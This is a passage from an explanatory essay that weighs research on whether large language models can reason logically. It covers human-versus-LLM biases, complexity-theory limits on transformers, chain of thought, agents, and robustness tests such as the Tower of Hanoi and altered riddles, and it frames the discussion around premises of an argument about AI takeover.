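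People tended to pick the two cards named in the rule, while models more often picked a card to which the rule didn't apply. These results alone cannot establish that people and LLMs share a mechanism, because two systems can show the same bias without working in the same way.

In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (June 2026, revised October), Studdiford and Lupyan tried to learn more about the mechanism by testing 142 people and 46 LLMs on 433 short stories about everyday events, each with a gap and two possible endings. In one, soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader has to say whether the soup gets warmer or colder. People chose the correct answer 71 percent of the time. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which are no longer leading models, scored 90 and 87 percent.

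Small changes of content had large effects. With coffee on the table instead of soup, 79 percent of people correctly said that it would get colder, but with stew, fewer than 1 percent did. Inattention does not explain such errors well. When the researchers asked a second group again about questions its members had missed, they estimated that an earlier mistake made another mistake on the same question about 3.8 times as likely, and people wrote justifications for their wrong answers. The stew result may have another explanation, though. Readers tend to assume that a stove matters if a story mentions someone turning it on, so they may have imagined a pot that the text left out. The researchers accept that the problems are somewhat ambiguous, so some "errors" may not be failures of reasoning.

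Studdiford and Lupyan then examined the open models' attention heads, components that move information between parts of a text. They measured how much each head responded to changes that should alter the answer, such as "north" to "south", and to changes that should not, such as "painting" to "mountain". Switching off the heads most sensitive to irrelevant content made the models much less like people. Switching off the heads most sensitive to abstract structure had less effect on this resemblance than switching off heads at random. They conclude that both people and LLMs rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday causal reasoning.

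The conclusion is well supported for the open models, but the evidence for people is indirect because the researchers could not switch off parts of a human brain. The conclusion also doesn't cover the most accurate models. GPT-5.2 resembled people less because it avoided their mistakes, and the researchers could not inspect its workings. Still, the comparison undermines the common inference that a system swayed by irrelevant content is not really reasoning. By that standard, most people would not really be reasoning in the soup example either.

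In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (October 2026), Ozeki, Ando and colleagues found nearly the opposite fault in reasoning models. They wrote 200 problems following ten patterns of inference, some of which textbook logic and ordinary judgement treat differently. One example starts from the fact that 2 + 2 is not 5 and concludes that, if 2 + 2 is 5, a blue car is standing outside. The argument is valid in classical logic, where "if p then q" is true whenever p is false, but most people would find it absurd. Conversely, anyone told "you may have cake or fruit" would infer that they may have cake, but this inference is not valid in standard formal systems.

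Four reasoning models and three ordinary LLMs judged whether each conclusion followed. Where textbook and everyday verdicts agreed that it did, all four reasoning models scored 100 percent. Where they disagreed, the researchers calculated a "formalist bias":

Formalist bias = share of answers matching the textbook − share matching everyday judgement

The bias score runs from −1 to 1, and a positive score means a model gave the textbook answer more often than the everyday one. The open reasoning model gpt-oss-120b gave the textbook answer 83.9 percent of the time and the everyday answer 8.9 percent, for a bias of 0.75. All four reasoning models had a positive bias, and all three ordinary models had a negative one. The fairest comparison is between two versions of a model called Olmo, trained further from the same base. The reasoning version scored 0.36 and the ordinary version −0.14. Under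 instructions to use strict formal logic, all the reasoning models scored above 0.85. Under instructions to use everyday interpretation, gpt-oss-120b's score fell only to about zero.

The everyday verdicts came from the literature in logic and linguistics, not from human participants, so the study does not measure how closely models match actual people. The patterns are also famous, and a model might recognise them from textbooks. Still, Ozeki and colleagues show that some LLMs follow formal rules where an ordinary speaker would ignore them, so it is wrong to describe all LLMs as fluent but unable to apply such rules.

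### Why human failure matters to the necessity premise

The necessity premise is false if it means that a system must apply logical rules correctly whatever the content of the problem. Most humans cannot do this. In an earlier study that Lampinen and colleagues cite, undergraduate mathematics majors and academic mathematicians scored below 50 percent on an abstract Wason task. Yet humans gained control over the planet, and some gained control over states.

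This argument does not show that power requires no reasoning, or that LLMs can reason. The two cases also differ, because humans gained their dominance over animals that reasoned less well, whereas an AI system would have to overcome humans, though they too make logical errors such as overlooking the 7 card.

A defender of the premise could better reply that quick answers to puzzles underestimate people. *50 years of the selection task* (Khemlani, 2018) describes an analysis of 228 Wason experiments in which Ragni and his colleagues attribute the choice of matching cards to intuition and the choice of possible counterexamples to deliberation. People also use diagrams and pen and paper, and they set up institutions such as courts, audits and scientific journals, where others look for mistakes that one person missed. People with more formal education also tend to reason better logically, though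 this may be partly because stronger reasoners stay in education longer. As Studdiford and Lupyan point out, someone who gets the story about Ali wrong can also step back and see the error. On this view, a takeover requires the ability to reason formally when it matters, with whatever help is available, and humans have that ability.

This is a much more plausible version of the necessity premise. It also changes what the inability premise has to claim. If people may use paper, time and colleagues, an LLM must be allowed a chain of thought, tools and other models to check its work. Lampinen and colleagues found that a written chain of thought could raise a strong model to fairly high accuracy on the abstract card problems. Most people who use algebra did not invent it, which weakens the objection that humans invented their own aids while LLMs borrow them. Proof checkers and calculators are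 also available to any system that can operate them.

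## Arguments that language models cannot reason in principle

Some sceptics think a general argument shows that no LLM, present or future, can reason, so nobody needs to test them on card puzzles or syllogisms.

### Brains, hurricanes and logic

The most ambitious argument of this kind applies to all computers. Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, hold that a machine equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out their reasoning roughly as follows:

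1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software.
3. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. No such model of a complex system is possible.
5. So nobody can engineer human-level intelligence.

"Complex" has a technical meaning here. In *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, the philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) lists seven features that a complex system must have. One is chaos, meaning that tiny differences at the start can lead to large differences later. Another is that the system's parts can change their functions over time. The weather and the stock market are standard examples of complex systems. Rapaport and Simon both reviewed the first edition, but the publisher describes the core argument of the second as the same.

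Rapaport objects mainly to the claim that no model of a complex system is possible. Landgrebe and Smith mean that such a model is strictly impossible, as a solution to the halting problem is. Mathematicians have proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. The proof supposes that such a program exists and derives a contradiction. Rapaport finds no comparable proof in the book, which surveys current mathematical methods, shows where they fall short, and cites the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg for the view that no breakthrough will come. This is much better support for the claim that we do not know how to model complex systems than for the claim that it cannot be done. Rapaport points out that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus, but their descendants invented it.

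Even a practical impossibility would be reassuring if it lasted for centuries, so the claim that engineers must emulate the brain matters more. Simon distinguishes copying a particular thing from making another thing of the same type. Perhaps no model can predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but scientists can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do. Likewise, uploading a person's mind may require an exact copy of their brain, but building a machine that reasons requires only something with the relevant abilities.

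Landgrebe and Smith also argue that intelligent beings cope with complex surroundings, and that computers cannot do so because they rely on approximate models. Simon answers that people don't cope especially well with hurricanes and market crashes, and that their best tools include imperfect computer models. If approximations are good enough for coping, then computers can use them too, and if they aren't, people can't cope either. The same reply applies to takeover, since a machine seeking power would face people who can't predict complex systems such as the stock market.

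Even if Landgrebe and Smith were right about human-level intelligence, it would not follow that machines cannot reason logically. They class systems with strict rules, which they call logic systems, among those that mathematics can model almost exactly. On their account, logic is one of the easier things to give a computer, and computers lack the rest of human intelligence. A defender of the necessity premise would have to show that a takeover requires the rest too. Simon ends his review with "I am still afraid", although he agrees with them about the limits of current AI.

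### Predicting words

A more common argument is that an LLM cannot reason because it only predicts words. But predicting words is the task, and the argument does not show that a network performs this task without any reasoning.

Suppose the training text contains many sums of two eight-digit numbers. There are about 8 × 10<sup>15</sup> such pairs, thousands of times more than the trillions of examples a developer might use, so almost none of them will appear in training. If the network still predicts the correct digits after the equals sign for new pairs, it cannot be looking the answers up. It must have some procedure for calculating them, perhaps the method children learn at school or a rougher one that usually works. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) gives a similar example from programming, in which the next token is the value of a variable after a long series of changes. Predicting that token requires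 keeping track of the changes, so predicting the next token sometimes involves solving a reasoning problem.

The argument is still right about what pre-training rewards, which is resemblance to the training text and not truth or validity. If most people who write about a card puzzle overlook the 7 card, a perfect predictor of their writing would overlook it too. This is a good reason not to treat fluent answers as proof of reasoning. But it is a reason to run tests, which the argument was supposed to make unnecessary. (LeCun's better-known complaint, that small errors multiply as an answer gets longer, is about reliability.)

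### How much one pass can compute

Theoretical computer scientists have found more exact limits. Nearly all LLMs are transformers, networks that pass text through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position in the text collect information from earlier positions, all at the same time. The number of layers stays the same however hard the problem is, which makes tasks difficult when each step depends on the one before.

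An example is the shell game. Five cups stand in a row with a ball under the cup in position 2, and someone swaps cups two at a time:

| Swap the cups in positions | The ball is now in position |
|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 4 |
| 1 and 3 | 4 |
| 4 and 5 | 5 |
| 5 and 1 | 1 |
| 3 and 2 | 1 |

A network that followed one swap per layer would need five layers here and a thousand for a thousand swaps. Combining neighbouring swaps is faster. The third and fourth swaps together move whatever is in position 4 to position 1, whatever is in 5 to 4, and whatever is in 1 to 5. If the network combines all the swaps in pairs, then combines the pairs, and so on, each round halves the number left. A series of 1,024 swaps takes ten rounds, and a series of about a million takes 20. The number of rounds grows slowly with the number of swaps, but a network with a fixed number of layers would eventually have too few.

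Theorists make this precise by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logical gates. The depth of a circuit is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output. The class TC<sup>0</sup> contains the problems that circuits can solve at a fixed depth, using a reasonable number of gates that compute "and", "or", "not" and majority votes. William Merrill, Ashish Sabharwal and others established that a transformer working in one pass, with realistic limits on numerical precision, can recognise only patterns in TC<sup>0</sup> (surveyed in Kolaitis and Sengupta, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, 2026). The shell game with five or more cups belongs to a class called NC<sup>1</sup>, whose circuits can deepen in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length, as in the pairing method. If TC<sup>0</sup> and NC<sup>1</sup> are different, no such transformer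 can solve every length of the game in one pass.

Most theorists believe that the classes are different, but nobody has proved it. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that nobody even knows whether TC<sup>0</sup> is smaller than PTIME, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. The shell game is not the only example. *Let Me Think!* (2025) gives evidence that a transformer in one pass cannot always tell whether two points in a network are connected, the kind of question a planner faces when looking for a route to a goal.

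Making the model bigger may not help. Merrill and Sabharwal show in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) that the layers would probably have to become intractably wide to escape TC<sup>0</sup>, though letting the number of layers grow slightly with the input probably extends what a transformer can compute. So sceptics are right that one pass has a limit, but the limit concerns inputs of unlimited length. A network with a hundred layers might have room for the 20 rounds of pairing that a million swaps require, and few inputs will ever be that long.

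### What written steps add

A person playing the shell game on paper would write down the ball's position after each swap: 4, 4, 5, 1, 1. An LLM can do the same. It needs only the last number and the next swap to write the next number, so it works out one swap per pass, however long the series is.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, analysed how much this adds. As Kolaitis and Sengupta state the results, the answer depends on how many steps the transformer may write for an input of n tokens:

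- If the number of steps grows only as the logarithm of n, the transformer remains within TC<sup>0</sup>.
- If it can grow as any fixed power of n, an idealised transformer can recognise exactly the patterns in PTIME.
- If it has no limit, the transformer can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer.

A Turing machine has a head that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. To imitate it, the transformer writes a token for each step, recording what the machine wrote and which way the head moved. The transformer has no tape, so it has to work out which symbol the head would now be reading. It adds up the recorded moves to get the head's position, finds the most recent earlier step at which the head was there, and looks up what the machine wrote at that step.

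Merrill and Sabharwal's construction changes the standard architecture slightly, according to *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026). *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) later proved that transformers using softmax attention, the kind developers use in practice, can also simulate any Turing machine if they write intermediate steps. This is a strong reply to the argument from prediction, because it means that a device that only emits one token after another can, in principle, carry out any algorithm. The proof does not show that actual models use the steps they write, and experiments in which models write meaningless filler instead give some reason to check whether they do.

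### A claimed ceiling for agents

Sikka and Sikka (2025) argue in *Hallucination Stations* that an LLM given N tokens, each represented by a list of d numbers, performs roughly N² × d operations. One small Llama model, for example, performed 109,243,372,873 operations on every 17-token input. Some tasks require more operations than the model performs. *Hallucination Stations* concludes that an LLM will get such tasks wrong or be right only by accident, that agents built on LLMs have the same limit, and that one agent cannot in general check another's work.

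But N² × d is roughly the work for one token, and a model can write thousands of tokens. A forum user called hwayne compared the mistake to saying that a processor cannot sort a list because it does only a fixed amount of work in each clock cycle. Sikka and Sikka do consider reasoning models. They offer what they call an intuition, not a proof, that each step still has the same limit and that models cannot write enough steps for many complex tasks. As in the shell game, a limit on each step need not limit the whole calculation. They are right that some tasks need too many steps. One of their examples is listing every string of a given length. With two symbols and a length of 40, there are about 1.1 trillion strings, more than any chatbot or person will write out. They also claim that an LLM cannot say how many strings there are, but the answer is 2<sup>40</sup>, which can be worked out without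 listing them.

The limit on how many operations a model can perform in a single pass is also higher than their examples suggest. One example is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The ordinary method takes 100³, or one million, multiplications for two 100 by 100 grids. But the grids contain 20,000 numbers, so the prompt has at least 20,000 tokens, and a single pass performs at least 20,000², or 400 million, operations. That is far more than the task requires, though the model may lack enough depth to do the operations in the right order, which is the limit that Merrill and Sabharwal studied.

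Sikka and Sikka's claim about checking is partly right. Hwayne objected that many problems, such as sudokus, are hard to solve but easy to check. However, Sikka and Sikka's main example is confirming that a route through 20 cities is the shortest possible, which is hard to check as well as to find. Comparing every route would mean examining about 10<sup>17</sup> of them. Human planners face the same number of routes, and they use good ones that may not be the shortest.

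Worst-case difficulty is a poor guide to how hard a particular case is, for people as well as for LLMs. There is also experimental evidence against the assumption that LLMs struggle most with the problems that are hardest in the worst case. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (*LLM Complexity*, November 2026) gave five open models twelve standard computing problems on lists of 10 to 100 numbers, without tools. They ranked the problems by how many tokens each model used and by worst-case difficulty, and found correlations between 0.008 and 0.213, where 1 is perfect agreement. To reach 50 percent accuracy, one model needed more tokens for sorting 80 numbers, which is easy for a computer, than for deciding whether some of the numbers add up to a target, a problem with no known method that is always fast. The researchers suggest that sorting requires a long and exact output, while a model can often solve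 the other problem without an exhaustive search.

A separate group of proofs shows that every LLM must give false answers to some questions. They use a diagonal argument, which goes through all possible models and chooses for each one a question whose correct answer differs from the model's output. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts that such questions exist but argues that errors can be extremely rare in practice. Ordinary programs are useful even though they also fail on some questions, as the halting problem shows.

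Vishal Sikka has since qualified his own conclusion. *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*, by Landymore, reports that he told *WIRED* that "you can build components around LLMs that overcome those limitations". *WIRED*'s article, *The Math on AI Agents Doesn't Add Up*, describes one such component. The start-up Harmonic translates an LLM's output into Lean, a language in which a program can mechanically check every step of a proof. Lean cannot check a history essay, and most of the decisions in gaining power are more like history essays than proofs. But an LLM with such components is still the sort of system people worry about, so Sikka's concession removes most of the argument's relevance to takeover.

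### Agents in the theory of 2026

Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave this concession a mathematical form in September, in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*. Many earlier results allow a different transformer, or more precise numbers, for longer inputs. Qiao and colleagues studied one fixed transformer on inputs of any length. They proved that if it stores its numbers to a fixed precision, it cannot do even basic arithmetic on all inputs, with or without a chain of thought. It fails because, in a very long text, rounding makes the numbers that mark each token's position start to repeat and reduces the very small weights that attention gives to some tokens to zero.

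They also proved that greater precision leaves a problem. For a transformer with L layers, changing one token of an input of length n, other than the last, can change the output scores by at most

C × (ln n)<sup>L−1</sup> / n

where C is a constant for that transformer. As n grows, the bound shrinks towards zero. But a single changed digit can change the answer to a sum, so on a long enough input the transformer cannot give the right answer with any fixed margin of confidence.

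An agent does not have this limit. In Qiao and colleagues' design, one transformer decides what to do next, another does it, and simple tools read from and write to a memory outside both. Each turn of the loop carries out one step of a Turing machine, and each transformer needs to write only a short output per turn, however long the original input is. The researchers proved that for any Turing machine, there is an agent of this kind that does the same job. This matters for the inability premise because a limit on the network alone can disappear once the network has an external memory. It also makes the negative result less surprising, since a person without paper would also fail at a sum of unlimited length.

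### What training finds

A theorem about what a network cannot do holds for every setting of its weights, so no amount of training can get round it. Theorems about what a network can do show only that some setting would work, usually one that theorists designed by hand and that training might never find. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) addresses this gap for tasks like the shell game, but Kolaitis and Sengupta still describe relating the theory to trained models as a central challenge.

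Sceptics can point to tasks that LLMs do poorly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) found no fundamental reason why transformers could not keep track of changing information, but noted that LLMs have difficulty doing it. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026) found that LLMs were 10,000 to 350,000 times slower than ordinary programs on formal tasks and far less reliable, and that more reasoning time did not consistently help. The speed difference matters less for an agent, which can write and run an ordinary program itself.

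Qiao and colleagues tested three models, none of them among the leading models of 2026, on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with between 1 and 30 operations. Each model either answered in one response or worked as an agent, choosing an operation, calculating it and storing the result. The agents' tools did none of the arithmetic. At 30 operations, the agents were more accurate by 18 to 35 percentage points. On short expressions they sometimes did worse, because every extra step was another chance to make a mistake. Over the whole set, working as an agent raised GLM4.5-air's accuracy from 73 to 83 percent. It still did operations in the wrong order 60 times and miscalculated 66 times, although the theorem guarantees that some agent built from transformers would make no mistakes.

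## Whether success survives a change of wording or size

The sceptics' best experimental evidence comes from the robustness test, in which researchers change a problem but leave its logic alone.

Two early studies made this kind of test popular. GSM-Symbolic, by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues, changed the names and numbers in school arithmetic problems, which lowered models' accuracy by 1 to 9 percentage points. Adding a remark that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer lowered some models' accuracy by up to 65 points, though OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, dropped only 17. Lukas Berglund and colleagues described the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". The curse affects facts learned in training, and the same models could reverse a statement in the prompt. The models in both studies are long out of date, and researchers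 have moved on to harder tests, including one that Mirzadeh co-led.

### Apple's four puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave reasoning models four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, which starts with a stack of discs on the first of three pegs, with the smallest on top. The solver has to move the stack to the third peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

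Three discs take seven moves. The small disc goes to the third peg, the middle disc to the second, and the small disc on top of the middle one. The large disc then goes to the third peg, the small disc back to the first, the middle disc to the third and the small disc to the third. The same idea works for any number of discs, n. The solver moves the top n − 1 discs out of the way, moves the largest disc, and then moves the other n − 1 on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves,

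M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1, so M(n) = 2<sup>n</sup> − 1

Five discs therefore take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

In Checker Jumping, a row of red checkers and a row of blue ones swap places by sliding or jumping forwards. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks by moving only the top ones. The exact point of collapse depended on the model, but these were typical:

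| Puzzle | What the researchers increased | Fewest moves needed | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Discs (n) | 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 | About 8 discs (255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Checkers of each colour (n) | (n + 1)² − 1 | About 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Pairs of actor and agent | 11 for three pairs | 3 pairs |
| Blocks World | Blocks | Roughly proportional to the number of blocks | By 30 blocks |

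The reasoning models included OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since overtaken. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, without tools, and a simulator checked every move. Ordinary LLMs did at least as well as the reasoning models on small puzzles. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds failed completely on large ones. As the puzzles approached the size at which a reasoning model failed completely, its chain of thought got shorter, although it was well below the length limit.

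The puzzles that needed the most moves were not always the hardest. Claude was almost perfect on the five-disc tower, which takes 31 moves, but failed the 11-move river crossing, where it made its first mistake as early as the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models saw few larger river crossings in training because they are rare on the web.

"The Illusion of Thinking" also tested models with a solution algorithm in the prompt. The researchers expected this to help a great deal, since carrying out a procedure should be easier than discovering one, but accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping still collapsed at about the same puzzle size as without the algorithm. For the Tower of Hanoi, this is good evidence that the models could not carry out a long procedure accurately. The Checker Jumping result is weaker evidence, because its algorithm tries each possible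 move and backs out of dead ends, so a model that follows it still has to search.

The scientist and author Gary Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, saw the study as support for an argument he has made since 1998, that neural networks generalise well to problems like those in their training data but tend to break down on problems unlike them. He found the Tower of Hanoi result embarrassing because programs that solve the puzzle are widely available online and Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, solved it by computer in 1957.

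Marcus concedes that many people also go wrong with eight discs, but says that they often fail for lack of memory, and that LLMs, with gigabytes of it, don't have that excuse. But most of an LLM's memory holds what it learned in training. To keep track of the discs, it has to rely on the text it has written so far, much as a person would rely on notes. Mirzadeh told Marcus that the Apple team was not denying that people have limits. The team's point was that giving the models the algorithm did not help them, and that "their process is not logical and intelligent". Shojaee and colleagues did not test people on the puzzles, so their study cannot show how many would write out 255 correct moves without touching a disc.

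### Output limits and impossible crossings

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that Claude Opus mostly wrote, argues that the experiment measured the wrong thing, partly because the models ran out of room for their answers. In someone else's rerun, a model cut its list of moves short "to avoid making this too long". In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, the programmer Simon Willison also considered the puzzles trick questions that grow until a model reaches its output limit.

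The token limit explains failures only on the tallest towers. Lawsen estimates that each move takes 10 tokens, so 12 discs need about 41,000 tokens and 13 need about 82,000, which is more than the 64,000 that Apple allowed. Eight discs need only about 2,600. Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit and suggests that the models ended their answers early. That would leave a correct but unfinished list of moves, whereas Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight discs the first wrong move usually came around move 40 or 50. They also removed the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's token selection, and its performance still collapsed.

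Lawsen's objection to the river crossings is much stronger. Apple's boat held three people, which is too few to get six or more pairs across, so Shojaee and colleagues had marked models wrong for not solving puzzles that have no solution. They dropped those cases in a revised version, along with towers of more than 12 discs, but replied that most models had already failed with three pairs, which is solvable.

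Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 discs, which takes 32,767 moves. They nearly always got it right, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Apple's researchers answer that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one shows little about understanding. This is a fair reply if the question is what the network can work out for itself, but it matters much less for an agent, which can run the program.

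Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran two of the puzzles on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. To shorten each answer, they asked for only a few moves at a time, starting from the current position. The model still began to fail at about eight discs, so the length of the answers did not fully explain the failures. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often moving discs back and forth without making progress.

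However, a larger puzzle is not always harder, for a model or a person. On River Crossing, Gemini reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat with four seats. That takes nearly 200 crossings, but they repeat a simple routine in which two pairs go over and one pair brings the boat back. Gemini had far more trouble with four or five pairs and three seats, where very few sequences of moves work.

In 2026 Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, called the Apple results "wrong" and blamed a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete. He told Quanta Magazine, in *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, that "modern models starting with GPT-5.5 do not suffer from this issue", but he gave no figures and said it would be interesting to revisit the results. OpenAI makes these models, so his word alone is not enough to establish the claim. However, the researchers Quanta interviewed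 all accepted that the newest systems may not fail in the ways earlier ones did.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, explains the improvement differently. He thinks LLMs mostly work by approximate retrieval, which means recalling and combining patterns similar to their training data. On his account, each model can imitate the steps of a procedure up to a certain length, which he calls its inference horizon. The Apple study found this limit for the models of 2025, and newer models have extended it unevenly, probably without learning the underlying algorithm.

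If Kambhampati is right, the collapse should return on larger puzzles. But a person who understands the algorithm perfectly will also make a mistake eventually, so a collapse at some size would not prove him right. A better test would be whether a model fails much sooner on unfamiliar puzzles than on famous ones of the same difficulty. Engineers can also get around the limit. A system that splits the work among many separate LLM calls has completed a Tower of Hanoi puzzle of more than a million moves.

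### The same problem in other words

Other researchers keep a problem the same size and change how they express it. In *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover*, Borah, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,108 questions about formal logic, family relations, number series and directions, and disguised them in ways that were supposed to leave the answers unchanged. For example, they gave a walking route detours that cancel out, or replaced the numbers in a series with the names of planets.

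Six leading models of 2025 lost 28.8 percent of their accuracy on average when the questions were disguised. At that rate, a model that got 80 percent of the original questions right would get about 57 percent of the disguised ones right. On the formal logic questions, GPT-5 fell from 98 to 56 percent. When asked to reason step by step, it scored 82 percent on the originals and 61 percent on the disguised versions, so the gap narrowed partly because it did worse on the originals.

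However, some of the rewrites change the meaning, even though two annotators checked them by hand. One turns "A is the brother of B" into a statement that A is the husband of B's sister-in-law. The husband of B's wife's sister also fits that description, and he need not be B's brother. Another replaces "humans are mammals" with a denial that, if something is not an animal, some human is not a mammal. In classical logic, denying "if p then q" means asserting p and denying q, so the new sentence adds the claim that something is not an animal. A model that rejects a faulty rewrite may be reasoning more carefully than its score suggests, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

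A wrong answer can hide correct reasoning, as one of GPT-5's mistakes shows. The researchers had replaced the numbers in a series with 32-character strings produced by a standard scrambling formula. GPT-5 recognised the numbers behind the strings, worked out that the gaps between them were successive square numbers, and correctly identified the missing term as 31. It then answered 141, the next number after the end of the series, instead of giving the missing term.

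Borah and colleagues report that people did almost equally well on both versions, with scores of up to 99 percent, but only two people took the test. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) make a much better comparison in *The Riddle Riddle*. They took 30 riddles from the internet and altered each one to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so counting the days is enough to explain it.

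Nine models answered every question ten times, and 100 people each answered six. The average scores were:

| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

About nine in ten of the models' mistakes on the altered riddles came from looking for a trick that was no longer there. Fascendini and colleagues found direct evidence that memory caused these mistakes. They gave each model the first 40 percent of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model reproduced a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version, as we would expect from approximate retrieval.

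The nine models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were recent at the time. All ran with extended reasoning switched off and had to explain their answers in one sentence, so the study measures their quick answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate, got 91 percent of the questions right and usually detected that the trick had been removed. People and models had almost the same overall accuracy, 65.8 and 67.9 percent, but a test with only one kind of riddle would have made one group look far better than the other, depending on the kind.

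### A thousand names in a queue

In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) varied both size and wording. They gave models a shuffled list of statements, such as "Amy is in front of Bob", that put between 4 and 1,024 people in order, and asked whether the person at one end was in front of the person at the other. They then reworded some of the statements, changing "Amy is in front of Bob" to "Bob is behind Amy", and asked again. They reason that a model that has mastered ordering should get both versions right at every size.

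With 1,024 names, GPT-4.1 got 77.5 percent of the original questions right, but it answered both versions of a question correctly only 56.8 percent of the time. Changing "in front of" and "behind" to "left" and "right" lowered its average over all sizes from 93.1 to 70.9 percent. Random guessing would get half the questions right. In these main tests, the models did little or no reasoning before they answered.

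Letting GPT-5.4 reason made a large difference:

| GPT-5.4 | Original wording | Equivalent wording |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, 4 to 1,024 names | 77.1% | 82.6% |
| High effort, 4 to 1,024 names | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| High effort, 2,048 names | 94.0% | 65.0% |

GPT-5.4 at high effort does very well on the robustness test for up to 1,024 names. It fails with 2,048 names, and none of its answers were cut off, so it did not fail for lack of space. But the researchers also changed how they presented the problem at that size, so the number of names may not be the only cause.

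The questions also have a shortcut. The person at the front of the queue appears in only one statement, which puts them ahead of someone. A solver who finds that statement can answer without working through the rest. A wrong answer may therefore mean that the model missed one sentence among 2,047, not that it can't follow a chain of inferences. Jiang and Zhai acknowledge the shortcut and warn against concluding from failures on their test that a model lacks all useful reasoning ability. They did not test people, who would presumably want to take notes and have several hours to work.

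### Right answers from unexpected rules

A model can also pass a test by using a rule that the test's designers did not intend. Researchers at the Santa Fe Institute looked for this with ConceptARC, a set of puzzles made of small coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev, 2023) found a large gap between people and the best models on these puzzles.

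Two years later, OpenAI's o3 had closed the gap in accuracy, at least when models received the grids as text. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) found that o3 solved 77.1 percent of the 480 puzzles. People had solved 73 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 66 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 60.2 percent.

Beger and colleagues also asked the models to state their rules, and compared these with rules that people had written. In one puzzle the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the colours that occur least often, sort them by their code numbers and take the second smallest. This rule fitted the examples and gave the right answer, but it depended on the colours' code numbers, not their positions, so it would soon fail if someone recoloured the grid. The best models used the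 intended idea considerably less often than people did.

This is strong evidence that the models' concepts differ from ours. It is weaker evidence about logic, because a rule that fits every example is a reasonable guess, and a solver can apply it without making a reasoning error. People also saw the puzzles as pictures, while the text versions gave colours as digits from 0 to 9. Someone who saw only the digits might well look for a pattern in their order. When the models worked from pictures, o3 scored 5.6 percent, or 29.2 percent if it could run code, yet many of the rules the models wrote were the intended ones. Accuracy therefore overstated the models' ability on text and understated it on pictures.

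Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, wrote 1,600 new puzzles of this kind in November and gave each one ten test grids instead of the usual few. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63 percent of the grids right, but every model solved all ten grids in fewer than 24 percent of the puzzles. Qwen scored 83 percent on puzzles about the centre of a grid and 33 percent on puzzles about counting.

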